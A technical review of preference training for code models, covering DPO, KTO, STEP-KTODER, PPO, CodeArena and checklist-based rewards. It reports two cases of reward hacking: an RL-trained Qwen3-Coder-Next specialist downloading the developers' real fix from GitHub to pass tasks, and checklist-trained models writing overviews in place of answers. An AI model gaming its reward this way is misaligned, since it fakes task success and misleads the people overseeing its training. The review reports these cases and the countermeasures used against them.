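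DPO did little to improve complexity, speed or conciseness. Five of the six models got worse on complexity. On speed, four models improved by only one or two problems each, while Magicoder lost thirteen. DPO helped most with conciseness, but the largest gain was only six problems.

DPO looks better on another measure, the share of passing programs that beat the APPS solution. Adding DPO raised this share for all six models on conciseness and for five on speed, but for only three on complexity. After DPO, 85.3% of Magicoder's passing programs were fast, up from 83.7%, even though the model solved fewer problems with a fast program. DPO seems to have changed the style of the working programs while somewhat reducing correctness, which is how Yin and colleagues explain the complexity scores.

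### How the preferred answer loses probability

DPO can reduce correctness partly because its loss can fall without the preferred answer becoming more likely. Yin and colleagues show this with an example of three possible answers. Suppose these are programs for the earlier `average` task. Program A is correct, B crashes on an empty list and C returns the median. The training data contains only one pair, with A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one.

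| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios. A's log-ratio is $\log(0.2/0.3)$, or about −0.4, so the model has become less likely to write the correct program. But B's log-ratio goes to minus infinity as B's probability approaches zero, so the gap grows without limit. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 at the start to 0.48 when B's probability reaches 0.001, and to about 0.01 when it reaches $10^{-20}$, which is not unusually small for a program of several hundred tokens. Meanwhile, the model writes the median program 80% of the time, up from 50%. The SFT loss, by contrast, rises from 1.20 to 1.61 when A's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

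DPO is derived from an objective that penalises moving away from the reference model across all possible answers. Training on a finite set of pairs enforces this penalty only on the programs in those pairs, which do not include C.

The example proves only that this outcome is possible under the loss. To test whether it happens in practice, the team trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 pairs and measured the probability of 500 preferred and rejected programs every 100 updates. SFT made the preferred programs more likely. DPO made both kinds less likely, with the rejected ones falling fastest, and the lost probability moved to the outputs that were already most likely. Earlier researchers had named this the squeezing effect, and it occurred even when SFT was run first.

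Whether this does harm depends on what the model was already likely to write. Yin and colleagues argue that when the preference is for speed, the model may already be likely to write a faster program than the preferred one, and they describe DPO as exploring better solutions. That description seems generous, because DPO on stored pairs never generates or times a new program, and its loss would shift probability to a slow program as readily as to a fast one.

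### How far the experiment supports SFT alone

On correctness, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 27.0% after SFT and 25.8% after both stages, a difference of six problems out of 500. A score at that level has a standard error of about two points from the choice of problems alone, so the difference means little by itself. The pattern across models is somewhat stronger evidence, since five got worse and one stayed the same. But all six were trained on the same pairs and tested on the same problems, so their results are not independent.

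The source of the training answers is a bigger concern. People or models with at least 32 billion parameters wrote them, and the largest model trained on them had 7 billion. This suits SFT, because the small model can learn to copy answers better than its own. It suits DPO less well, since *PLUM* got better results from a model's own programs and mistakes. Yin and colleagues' security pairs rely on planted vulnerabilities, and DPO alone raised security by at most 3.5 points, while SFT raised it by 12.8 to 16.6. They did not test DPO on each model's own programs, so their results do not show whether SFT beats DPO in general.

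In these results, a second stage after SFT on the same stored pairs improves correctness too little to justify the extra training time. SFT took 122 minutes on the correctness data, and both stages together took 344.

The team also tried a combined loss, called Adaptive Preference Optimization, to stop the preferred answer from losing probability:

$$L_{\text{APO}} = \alpha L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

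Here $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens. It is low when the model assigns the answer a low probability, so the SFT term dominates at first and the DPO term dominates later. CodeDPO also adds an SFT term, but with a fixed weight. On correctness, the combined loss matched SFT for two models and did worse for four, including Qwen2.5-Coder 7B at 24.8%. On conciseness, it beat the two-stage training for five of six models. Its speed scores look doubtful because three of them (3.1%, 6.9% and 21.9%) do not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 500.

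### Ling-Coder-Lite and a preference for better explanations

A much larger preference stage had a similarly small effect on coding scores. In *Every Sample Matters*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe Ling-Coder-Lite, a code model from the Chinese company Ant Group that uses 2.75 billion of its 16.8 billion parameters for each token. After SFT on 18.8 million examples, they trained it with DPO on 1.4 million pairs, including hundreds of thousands about code. The rest covered mathematics and general language.

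Some of the pairs came from public datasets. For the others, a teacher model wrote questions from code snippets, as in OSS-Instruct, and several models, including Ling-Coder-Lite itself, answered them. A 70-billion-parameter reward model then ranked the answers to each question. The team dropped questions whose best answer scored too low, a step they describe as crucial.

They report that DPO made the model significantly better at open-ended answers, with no substantive change on standard benchmarks. They give no before-and-after scores, so the size of either effect is unknown. The result is plausible because the reward model scores an answer from its text without running any code. It can therefore score a clear explanation above a muddled one, but may miss a bug that a test would catch. DPO also used a learning rate less than a hundredth of SFT's, which limits how much the model could gain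 or lose. The team plans online training with execution feedback for future versions.

### Offline pairs against online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new programs throughout training. Each program gets a reward, often from running tests, and the update makes programs with higher rewards more likely. In the three-program example, the model would write program C about half the time at first. C would fail its tests, so training would make it less likely. DPO on stored pairs doesn't make this correction because C isn't in any of the pairs.

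*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier form of that example to argue for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online method. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and reinforces answers that do better than predicted. In that version of the example, the reference model never writes the third answer. A model that writes it 90% of the time can have zero DPO loss, but PPO's penalty rules such a model out.

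They then compared the methods on APPS with three sizes of Code Llama. For PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests determined which were right. If none was, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred program. The pass@5 scores on the introductory problems were:

| Code Llama | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | PPO (%) |
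|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

Every model scored lower after DPO than after SFT alone. PPO helped the two larger models but not the smallest, and its advantage was greatest on hard problems. On interview-level problems, the 34B model scored 10.1% after SFT, 9.3% after DPO and 18.0% after PPO. Model size probably matters because a model must sometimes write a correct program before it can receive a reward for passing the tests.

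On CodeContests, a harder set of contest problems, DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs lowered the 34B model's score from 15.2% to zero. The model had begun to write meaningless fragments. The falling probability of preferred answers could cause this, but a collapse this complete suggests a faulty training run rather than the best DPO can do. *CodeDPO* and *PLUM* both report gains from preference training, though on easier benchmarks.

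PPO was also sensitive to its setup. In its basic form, it cut the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues raised the score to 44.4% by using larger batches, rescaling the reward signal and slowly updating the reference model towards the model in training. Part of PPO's lead may therefore come from the effort they put into tuning it.

Online training can also teach a model to use error messages, which do not appear in a pair of finished programs. In *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a Llama model had up to three attempts at each CodeContests problem. If an attempt failed the public tests, the model received the results and tried again. Hidden tests helped determine the final reward, so that the model would not be rewarded for copying expected outputs from the feedback.

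Training with PPO in this way raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 27.5% to 40.1% on the test problems, while SFT on successful conversations from the same model left it at 27.2%. Some of the improvement from PPO came from better first attempts, but much of it came from fixing failed ones. Before training, the model often responded to an error message by submitting the same program again. When the researchers replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer programs.

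The gain was smaller when the model could generate 100 programs per problem and submit ten, with the score rising from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of the model's answers. They did not compare against DPO, so the experiment shows what online training adds to SFT but not how much of that gain DPO could have achieved.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

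Alibaba's models show how practice has changed. The company finished training Qwen2.5-Coder with DPO in 2024. In 2025, it trained Qwen3-Coder by reinforcement learning on real-world tasks that take many steps, according to its announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The infrastructure could run 20,000 environments in parallel.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, describe the next step in more detail. After SFT, they trained four specialist models and then distilled them into one, meaning that a single model learned from the output of all four. Two of the specialists used reinforcement learning:

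- One wrote programs in a single reply. Its tasks covered library use, several programming languages and secure coding as well as contest problems. Other models wrote the tests, and the team kept those on which independently written solutions agreed most.
- The other worked on whole software projects over many steps. The team removed tasks that were too easy or had unreliable failures, and penalised runs that never finished and badly formed commands.

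The report describes no DPO stage, but rankings of answers shaped the SFT data. For each request, strong in-house models wrote several answers, and a judging model ranked them by comparing every pair on accuracy, usefulness and style. According to Cao and colleagues, this made the model's style more consistent and its writing clearer, similar to DPO's effect on Ling-Coder-Lite.

A model trained online keeps trying new things, so it can find ways to earn the reward without doing the work. As the software specialist improved, it learned to reconnect its copy of a project to GitHub and download the developers' real fix. The team could not cut off the network, because legitimate solutions also need it to install packages. They blocked any command that combined a repository link with a download tool, then inspected runs by hand to check that the cheating had stopped. Training on stored pairs doesn't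 give a model this opportunity, although the pairs may contain programs that cheat.

Other open models of the period followed a similar path. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) lists four stages, none of them DPO: further training on software engineering data, SFT, reinforcement fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for agents. For *SWE-Universe* (2026), researchers turned real software projects into tasks, each with a script that reports success or failure, and used the result as the reward. With this training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from about 32% to 42.0% on a benchmark of bug repairs in several languages. The 42.0% is the highest point on the training curve, so it probably overstates the gain a little.

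Training no longer requires stored preference pairs, even for questions whose answers tests cannot check. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about a software project, first with SFT on 1,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning. A judge model compared each new answer with a reference answer and scored it on five criteria, giving correctness more weight than clarity to discourage fluent but wrong answers. A different judge model did the final evaluation.

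Some developers still use DPO. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, uses it as the final training stage for the instruction-tuned version. ByteDance built about 20,000 pairs from the model's own answers to difficult requests, using unit tests in a sandbox to separate good programs from bad ones. Because the model wrote both programs in each pair and neither contained a planted fault, the pairs avoid two weaknesses of the data that Yin and colleagues used. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) adapts preference training to security by following SFT with a preference stage that concentrates on the security-relevant parts of a program.

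DPO probably remains in use partly because it takes little compute. A developer can generate and test the programs once, store the pairs and train on them without running any code. Yin and colleagues did all their training on a single workstation with four graphics processors.

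## STEP-KTODER and locating the faulty part of a program

A preference pair shows which of two programs is better, but not which lines make it better. A forty-line program can fail because of one wrong operator, yet DPO treats all forty lines as the rejected answer. If both programs open with the same lines, those lines add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel in the loss. After the first difference, the model predicts each token from a context that differs between the two programs, so even identical lines no longer cancel, and training can make correct code less likely.

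In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by testing each function of a program separately. Their method, STEP-KTODER, builds on KTO, the alternative to DPO that *PLUM* also used.

### KTO learns from single labelled programs

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point. Each answer needs only a label of good or bad. With $h(y)$ for the same log-ratio as in DPO, the loss is

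$$L_{\text{KTO}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

(The full version also has a weight for each case, which helps when one label is much more common.)

The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. If training raises the probability of every answer, $z_0$ rises too, and a good answer gains nothing from the increase. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require many new samples, so the software pairs each request in a batch with the answer to a different request, averages the log-ratios, and uses zero if the average is negative.

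In the earlier DPO example, the good program had a log-ratio of +2 and the bad one had −3. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0.5$, the good program's loss is $1 - \sigma(0.15)$, or about 0.46, and the bad one's is $1 - \sigma(0.35)$, or about 0.41.

KTO's gradient for an answer is largest when the answer's log-ratio is near $z_0$ and shrinks as the log-ratio moves away in either direction, whereas DPO's is largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. KTO therefore learns less from an answer whose label strongly conflicts with the model's current probabilities. This helps if a faulty test produced the label, but KTO may also learn almost nothing from a difficult example with a correct label.

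KTO can use problems for which the sampled programs all passed or all failed, whereas DPO has to drop them. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' main comparison, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics from 40.0% to 53.5%, but raised its HumanEval score only from 30.1% to 30.9%, a difference of about one problem.

### A label for each function

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, had already applied KTO to the separate steps of mathematical solutions, using a Llama model to judge each step. Accuracy on 500 competition-style problems rose from 53.4% to 63.2%. Code has no standard unit that corresponds to a step of reasoning. Nechnech and colleagues chose the function, because software can run it separately:

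1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model rewrites a known solution as several functions. The problems come from APPS and TACO, another collection of programming problems. The team keeps a rewrite only if it passes the original tests.
2. The same model writes test inputs for each function, and running the known solution supplies the expected outputs.
3. The pipeline empties the functions, leaving their names, parameters and descriptions. The model being trained fills them in eight times.
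4. The original tests label each whole program. To label a function, the pipeline puts it into the known solution in place of the original version and runs its tests there.
5. For each problem, the team keeps at most one passing and one failing program. They prefer failing programs that contain both correct and faulty functions.

The training loss for a program $y$ with functions $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

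$$L = L_{\text{KTO}}(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_{\text{KTO}}(s_i).$$

The sum covers only functions with valid tests, and each function's log-ratio covers only its own tokens. If fewer than two functions have labels, the team uses the first term alone, since a single function's label would mostly duplicate the program's label.

Because the expected outputs come from a working program, a mistake shared by candidate programs cannot corrupt them, as it can in CodeDPO. The tests also caught 92.6% of nearly 28,000 small faults that the team planted in the known solutions. However, this approach narrows the range of problems. More than half of the TACO problems that entered step 1 failed it, and the 5,018 problems left from both collections are mostly easy.

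### One faulty function among four

Suppose that a task gives lines such as `"Ana,7"` and asks for the student with the highest average score. The model writes this program (the example is invented):

```python
def parse(line):
    name, score = line.split(",")
    return name, float(score)

def group(rows):
    scores = {}
    for name, score in rows:
        scores.setdefault(name, []).append(score)
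    return scores

def average(n):
    return sorted(n)[len(n) // 2]

def best_student(lines):
    scores = group(parse(line) for line in lines)
    return max(scores, key=lambda name: average(scores[name]))
```

The third function, `average`, returns the median instead of the mean. If Ana has scores of 1, 8 and 9 and Ben has a single 7, the program picks Ana, although Ben has the higher average, so the whole program fails. `best_student` would also fail if the pipeline tested it in this program, because it calls `average`. It passes inside the known solution, where `average` is correct.

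At the start of training, all log-ratios and reference points are zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the whole-program loss pushes every token down with a strength of $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. The function-level loss has a quarter of that strength, because there are four functions. If training could adjust each token's log-probability directly, one step of size 1 would change it by:

| Function | Label | Whole-program loss only | Both losses |
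|---|---|---|---|
| `parse` | Correct | −0.025 | −0.019 |
| `group` | Correct | −0.025 | −0.019 |
| `average` | Faulty | −0.025 | −0.031 |
| `best_student` | Correct | −0.025 | −0.019 |

The correct functions still lose probability, but more slowly than the faulty one. Only the function-level term penalises the faulty function alone, although Nechnech and colleagues describe their whole method that way when they illustrate it with a similar program. The balance can change later, because the whole-program term has less effect as the program's log-ratio falls.

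The two kinds of label can also conflict. If the original tests gave every student a single score, the median would equal the average and the program would pass. Training would then raise the correct functions by 0.031 and `average` by only 0.019. The training set for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder contained 1,397 such conflicts, and leaving them out removed the method's advantage over KTO on BigCodeBench-Hard.

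However, some of these conflicts may be harmless. If the known `average` returns 0 for an empty list and the candidate's version crashes, a test can mark the candidate as faulty even though `group` never produces an empty list.

### A gain of two tasks

The team compared STEP-KTODER with DPO, KTO and Target-DPO, a variant of DPO that Wu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025). For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, the scores in per cent were:

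| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 61.9 | 35.6 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 63.0 | 36.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Target-DPO | 80.5 | 63.0 | 35.1 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 83.5 | 62.4 | 36.7 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| STEP-KTODER | 83.5 | 63.0 | 36.7 | 12.8 | 12.7 |

According to Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024), BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 tasks, each of which needs more than two software libraries and had been solved by fewer than half of the models on the leaderboard at the time. Given that total, the original model solved 15 tasks, DPO and KTO raised this to 17, and STEP-KTODER raised it to 19. The STEP-KTODER paper reports the last gain of two tasks as a relative improvement of 11.3%, which sounds larger.

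Across three training runs with different random seeds, KTO solved 16, 17 and 17 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard, an average of 11.3%, while STEP-KTODER solved 19 each time. STEP-KTODER also scored higher than KTO in all three comparisons on LiveCodeBench, by an average of 1.4 points. Their averages on the other benchmarks differed by at most 0.2 points. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

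Every run used the same 148 tasks, so comparing seeds does not show whether the gain would carry over to other hard tasks. At this score level, the choice of tasks alone gives a single score a standard error of nearly three points. The default setting is also the one that did best when the team compared settings on these benchmarks. However, STEP-KTODER beat KTO on BigCodeBench-Hard for all three other models tested, though by only one task each. A small real benefit seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

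The comparison with KTO is the fairest because both methods used the same programs and whole-program labels. DPO could use only problems with both a passing and a failing program. Target-DPO had its own 59,000 pairs, but the team trained it at one twentieth of the learning rate that Wu and colleagues used for 7-billion-parameter models, which may partly explain its low scores.

### Do the labels find the fault?

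The evidence for the function labels themselves is much stronger. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that had both correct and faulty functions, replaced some functions with versions from the known solution, and ran the original tests again. Replacing the functions labelled faulty repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% for the same number of functions chosen at random and 1.2% for functions labelled correct.

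In the quarter that still failed, the remaining fault was presumably in a function whose tests had missed it or that had no tests. The paper describes a task about pairing shoes in which the only test for one function used an empty list, and both functions passed their tests although the program was wrong. The method therefore still needs the whole-program label. When the team trained on function labels alone, the BigCodeBench-Hard score stayed at about 10%, where it had started.

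The team also tried replacing the test runs with an LLM judge. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, received each function with its tests and predicted whether it would pass. Across 88,469 functions, it correctly identified 94.1% of those that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed.

The second error matters more because the training set had about 2.5 correct functions for every faulty one. At the measured rates, about 56% of the functions the judge marked as faulty would be correct. Training with the judge's labels lowered the BigCodeBench-Hard score to 9.5%, or 14 tasks, one fewer than before any preference training.

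This result concerns one small model, which had to predict test results that a computer could get by running the tests. Lin and colleagues' judge had an easier task in one respect, because it could compare each step with a reference solution.

### Finding the important tokens by comparing programs

*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) locates the important code without testing each part. It uses CodeDPO's ranking to pair correct and incorrect programs for the same task, then finds the text that each pair shares at the beginning and end. The part in between gets double weight in the loss. The shared beginning cancels out in the loss, and the method ignores the ending of the rejected program because a correct ending may follow a mistake.

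When the model continued from a correct middle part, about 90% of its programs were right, compared with 3% when it continued from an incorrect one. Part of this gap arises because a model that writes from left to right cannot go back and fix the mistake. Focused-DPO raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 84.1% to 87.8% on HumanEval+, while ordinary DPO reached 85.4%. The extra weight made little difference on this benchmark, since the model solved only one problem fewer without it. With a weight of five, the score fell to 76.8%.

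Target-DPO, first called IterPref, takes its preference pairs from debugging. A language model writes a program and revises it until the program passes its tests. The final version becomes the preferred answer, and an earlier version becomes the rejected one. In the student program above, the only changed line might be the one inside `average`. The loss penalises only that line of the rejected version but rewards the whole corrected version.

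Because the loss now counts the shared lines only in the correct program, they no longer cancel, and the loss trains the model to write the entire correct program, much as SFT does. The results fit this explanation. On the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, SFT on the corrected programs raised the average of HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions from 63.6% to 80.4%. Target-DPO with an added SFT term reached 81.9%, so penalising the faulty lines added at most 1.5 points to SFT's gain of nearly 17. When Wu and colleagues also limited the reward to the changed lines, the model lost its basic ability to write programs.

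*SkelDPO* (Yu, 2026) is meant to make programs faster. It takes the five fastest and five slowest correct solutions to each problem and finds the tokens common to all the fast ones and those common to all the slow ones. It replaces everything else with placeholders, leaving a fast and a slow "skeleton". Ordinary DPO on whole programs makes up 80% of the loss, and DPO on the skeletons makes up the other 20%.

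A token that appears in every fast solution may not be what makes them fast. Nearly all of them will contain `return`, for example. On Mercury, a benchmark of correctness and speed, SkelDPO solved 63.3% of tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, compared with 59.3% for CodeDPO. The speed score, which gives credit only to correct programs, differed less, at 45.0% for SkelDPO and 43.7% for CodeDPO. The improvement on this benchmark seems to come from solving more tasks rather than writing faster solutions.

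## CodeArena and checklists for answers that tests cannot judge

Many requests to a coding assistant contain instructions that unit tests cover only in part. Here is an invented one:

> Make a web page that lists these hotel bookings in a table, with the total price at the bottom right. Start every JavaScript function name with `booking`. Below the code, explain in at most three sentences how to change the currency.

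A test can compare the total with the right figure, a parser can list the function names, and a short script can count the sentences. None of these can check whether the explanation makes sense, and the layout is easier to judge by looking at the page. A developer who trains and evaluates a model only with tests ignores the explanation and the layout. The developer can instead compare whole answers with each other or break the request into a checklist.

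### How CodeArena compares answers

Yang, Yang and colleagues took the first approach in *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (2024). Their benchmark, CodeArena, has 397 requests in 40 categories and 44 programming languages. They collected programming questions from the web, had a language model sort them into categories, and sampled about 2,000 evenly across the categories. Four annotators picked 822 of these and wrote new requests based on them. Four senior developers then voted on whether each request was valid and solvable, and the team kept those that at least three accepted. The requests read like messages from real users, such as "huggingface dataset move all the columns to metadata, except two, problem and solution".

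People wrote CodeArena's requests, but a model compares the answers. GPT-4o receives a request with two answers, one from the model under test and one from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and picks the better one or declares a tie. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. The main score is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. CodeArena therefore measures human preference only if GPT-4o's choices match those of programmers, and the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) states the same condition.

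Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, collected programmers' preferences through a code editor extension that offered two completions at a time and recorded more than 11,000 choices. Preferences were much the same across programming languages but varied with the kind of task, which suggests that CodeArena's 40 categories matter more than its 44 languages.

### High test scores with low win rates

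Yang and colleagues' scores show how far the two kinds of measure can disagree:

| Model | HumanEval (%) | CodeArena win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 92.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 85.4 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 92.7 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 88.4 | 43.1 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 83.5 | 15.4 |

(The 14B model is missing because its published win and tie rates add up to more than 100%.)

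CodeQwen1.5 solved three fewer HumanEval problems than Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, but its CodeArena win rate was 58 points lower. The general model also beat the 32B code model by five points on CodeArena, although it solved 12 fewer HumanEval problems. CodeArena has about 400 requests, so chance could explain part of that five-point gap.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to presentation. Open code models often reply with bare code, while the leading closed models add explanations and formatting, which HumanEval does not score. This explanation is probably partly right, but CodeArena also covers web pages, databases and less common languages, and some of the weaker models may have written worse code there.

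The team also trained a model, Qwen2.5-SynCoder, entirely on synthetic instructions. Qwen2.5-72B wrote new questions inspired by web pages, and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote several answers to each. Generated tests and a scoring model then selected the answers, much as for Qwen2.5-Coder itself. This data made up about 19 billion tokens, and GPT-4o wrote another billion, which the team saved for the end of training. SynCoder started from the same 32-billion-parameter base as Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model, so the two are easy to compare:

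| Measure | SynCoder (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| MBPP | 86.2 | 90.2 |
| MBPP+ | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| MultiPL-E, eight languages | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| CodeArena win rate | 49.2 | 68.9 |

Synthetic instructions were enough to match Alibaba's model on most of the tests, but not on CodeArena. Alibaba's recipe also relied heavily on synthetic data, so this gap doesn't show that such data cannot teach a model to give answers people like. Alibaba's training ended with DPO, whereas Yang and colleagues describe only SFT for SynCoder. DPO may account for some of the gap, but no experiment isolates its effect. SynCoder's CodeArena score was still improving as the team added data, and was higher when the GPT-4o examples came last.

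CodeArena's fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, is also outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini already beat it on 89.3% of requests in 2024, which leaves little room to rank the models of late 2026 by win rate.

### A checklist for the bookings page

A win rate shows how often a model's answers were better but not which instructions they followed. Checklist evaluation turns a request into yes-or-no questions that a program or an LLM judge answers. These questions are specific to one request, whereas Alibaba's filter applied the same nine criteria to every training example.

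Suppose that answer A gets the total right and puts it in the right place, but names one function `formatPrice` and takes four sentences to explain the currency. Answer B follows every instruction about presentation, but its code joins the prices as text, so bookings of 80 and 95 give a total of `08095`. With invented weights for importance, the checklist might look like this:

| Item | Checked by | Weight | A | B |
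|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total correct? | Test | 100 | Yes | No |
| Is the total at the bottom right? | LLM judge, from a screenshot | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Does every function name start with `booking`? | Parser | 40 | No | Yes |
| Does the explanation have at most three sentences? | Script | 20 | No | Yes |
| Does the explanation make clear how to change the currency? | LLM judge | 60 | Yes | Yes |

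B wins by 80% to 60% if every item counts equally, but A wins by 79% to 64% if the items are weighted. If an answer has to satisfy every item, both fail. The scoring rule therefore determines which answer is preferred in a preference pair, and whether there is a pair at all. Counting every item equally seems wrong here, since a hotel can't use a page that gets the total wrong. But if the hotel's software automatically rejects badly named functions, A is no more usable than B.

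### Meeting each instruction and meeting them all

Benchmarks of instruction following for code often report both the share of individual instructions a model follows and the share of requests in which it follows all of them. In *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (April 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues from Yale and ByteDance tested models on the Python parts of two such benchmarks, using an LLM to judge each item. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed 94.6% of the individual instructions in CodeIF but followed every instruction in only 66.7% of requests. On IFEvalCode, whose requests have fewer instructions, the figures were 93.9% and 85.7%.

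Small failure rates add up over several instructions. If a model meets each instruction 94.6% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet seven in a row about 68% of the time.

Real failures are not independent, so the two measures can rank models differently. On CodeIF, Kimi K2 met 82.9% of individual instructions, compared with 70.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-OSS-20B met every instruction in 36.5% of requests, compared with 29.3% for Kimi K2, presumably because its failures were concentrated in fewer answers.

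Huang and colleagues also built IFCodeBench, which has 530 problems whose instructions a program can check. By this check, GPT-5.2 followed every instruction in 96.5% of problems with one to three instructions, 90.8% of those with four to six, and 76.8% of those with seven or more. With an LLM judge, the figures were 95.1%, 87.7% and 81.6%. The two methods can differ a lot for a single model, although the team describes them as closely aligned. On problems with seven or more instructions, Seed-OSS-36B scored 64.0% by the program check and 79.2% by the LLM judge.

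Newer tests use different tasks, so their scores do not show whether models have improved on CodeIF. *Harness-IF* (August 2026) tests coding agents with an average of about 19 rules per run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the rules and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed 83.1%. All 12 models did worse on rules that went against their usual behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.7 followed 78.6% of these. An LLM judge contributed to 87% of the verdicts.

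*LIFT* (October 2026), which covers general documents, tested whether constraints elsewhere in a document make a model worse at following those in one section. Each step up in the density of constraints elsewhere reduced GPT-5.5's performance by about 1.5% and the much smaller GPT-5 nano's by 5.5%. Long lists of instructions seem to be a bigger problem for small models, the ones developers most often train on synthetic data.

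### From checklist scores to preference pairs

A checklist can also supply training data. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way to turn scores into pairs for DPO:

1. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. Four small models answered each one, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct studied the answers for ways to fail. It wrote these up as yes-or-no items, each with a weight from 0 to 100.
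2. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two new answers to each instruction.
3. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the pipeline averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, its result (0 or 100) was averaged with the judge's score.
4. The pipeline combined the items by weight and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one item. The answer with the higher total became the preferred one.

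With the weights above, A would become the preferred bookings page. The pair would probably also pass the last step, because the total is correct in one answer and wrong in the other.

The table compares checklists with two other ways of labelling answers for DPO. The FollowBench column gives the share of requests for which the model met every constraint, the InFoBench column gives the share of individual requirements met, and the last two columns give win rates in general conversation. All figures are percentages.

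| Source of the labels | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists also raised the average on IFEval, a test of mostly formal constraints, from 77.3% to 78.6%. They were the only source of labels that improved all five benchmarks, although the reward model did much better on AlpacaEval. The comparison with the same judge suggests that splitting the request into items made the difference. The way the items were written also mattered, since FollowBench reached only 72.8% when the large model wrote them from the request alone, without seeing any failed answers. The FollowBench score was 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% without the judge.

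In early experiments with checklists, models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the team added an item to every checklist asking whether the response addresses the request directly. The judge was ten times the size of the model it helped to train, and scoring took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half but made the FollowBench gains less consistent. Checklist training was also less effective than SFT when starting from the untuned base model, raising FollowBench from 38.8% to 51.7%, compared with 55.8% for SFT on the conversation data.

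These experiments concern general instructions, and averaging the test and judge scores would suit code badly. If a test proved that a page's total was wrong and scored it 0, but the judge gave that item 90, the average would be 45. The test result should probably override the judge's score for anything that a test can settle.

### A code-specific counterpart

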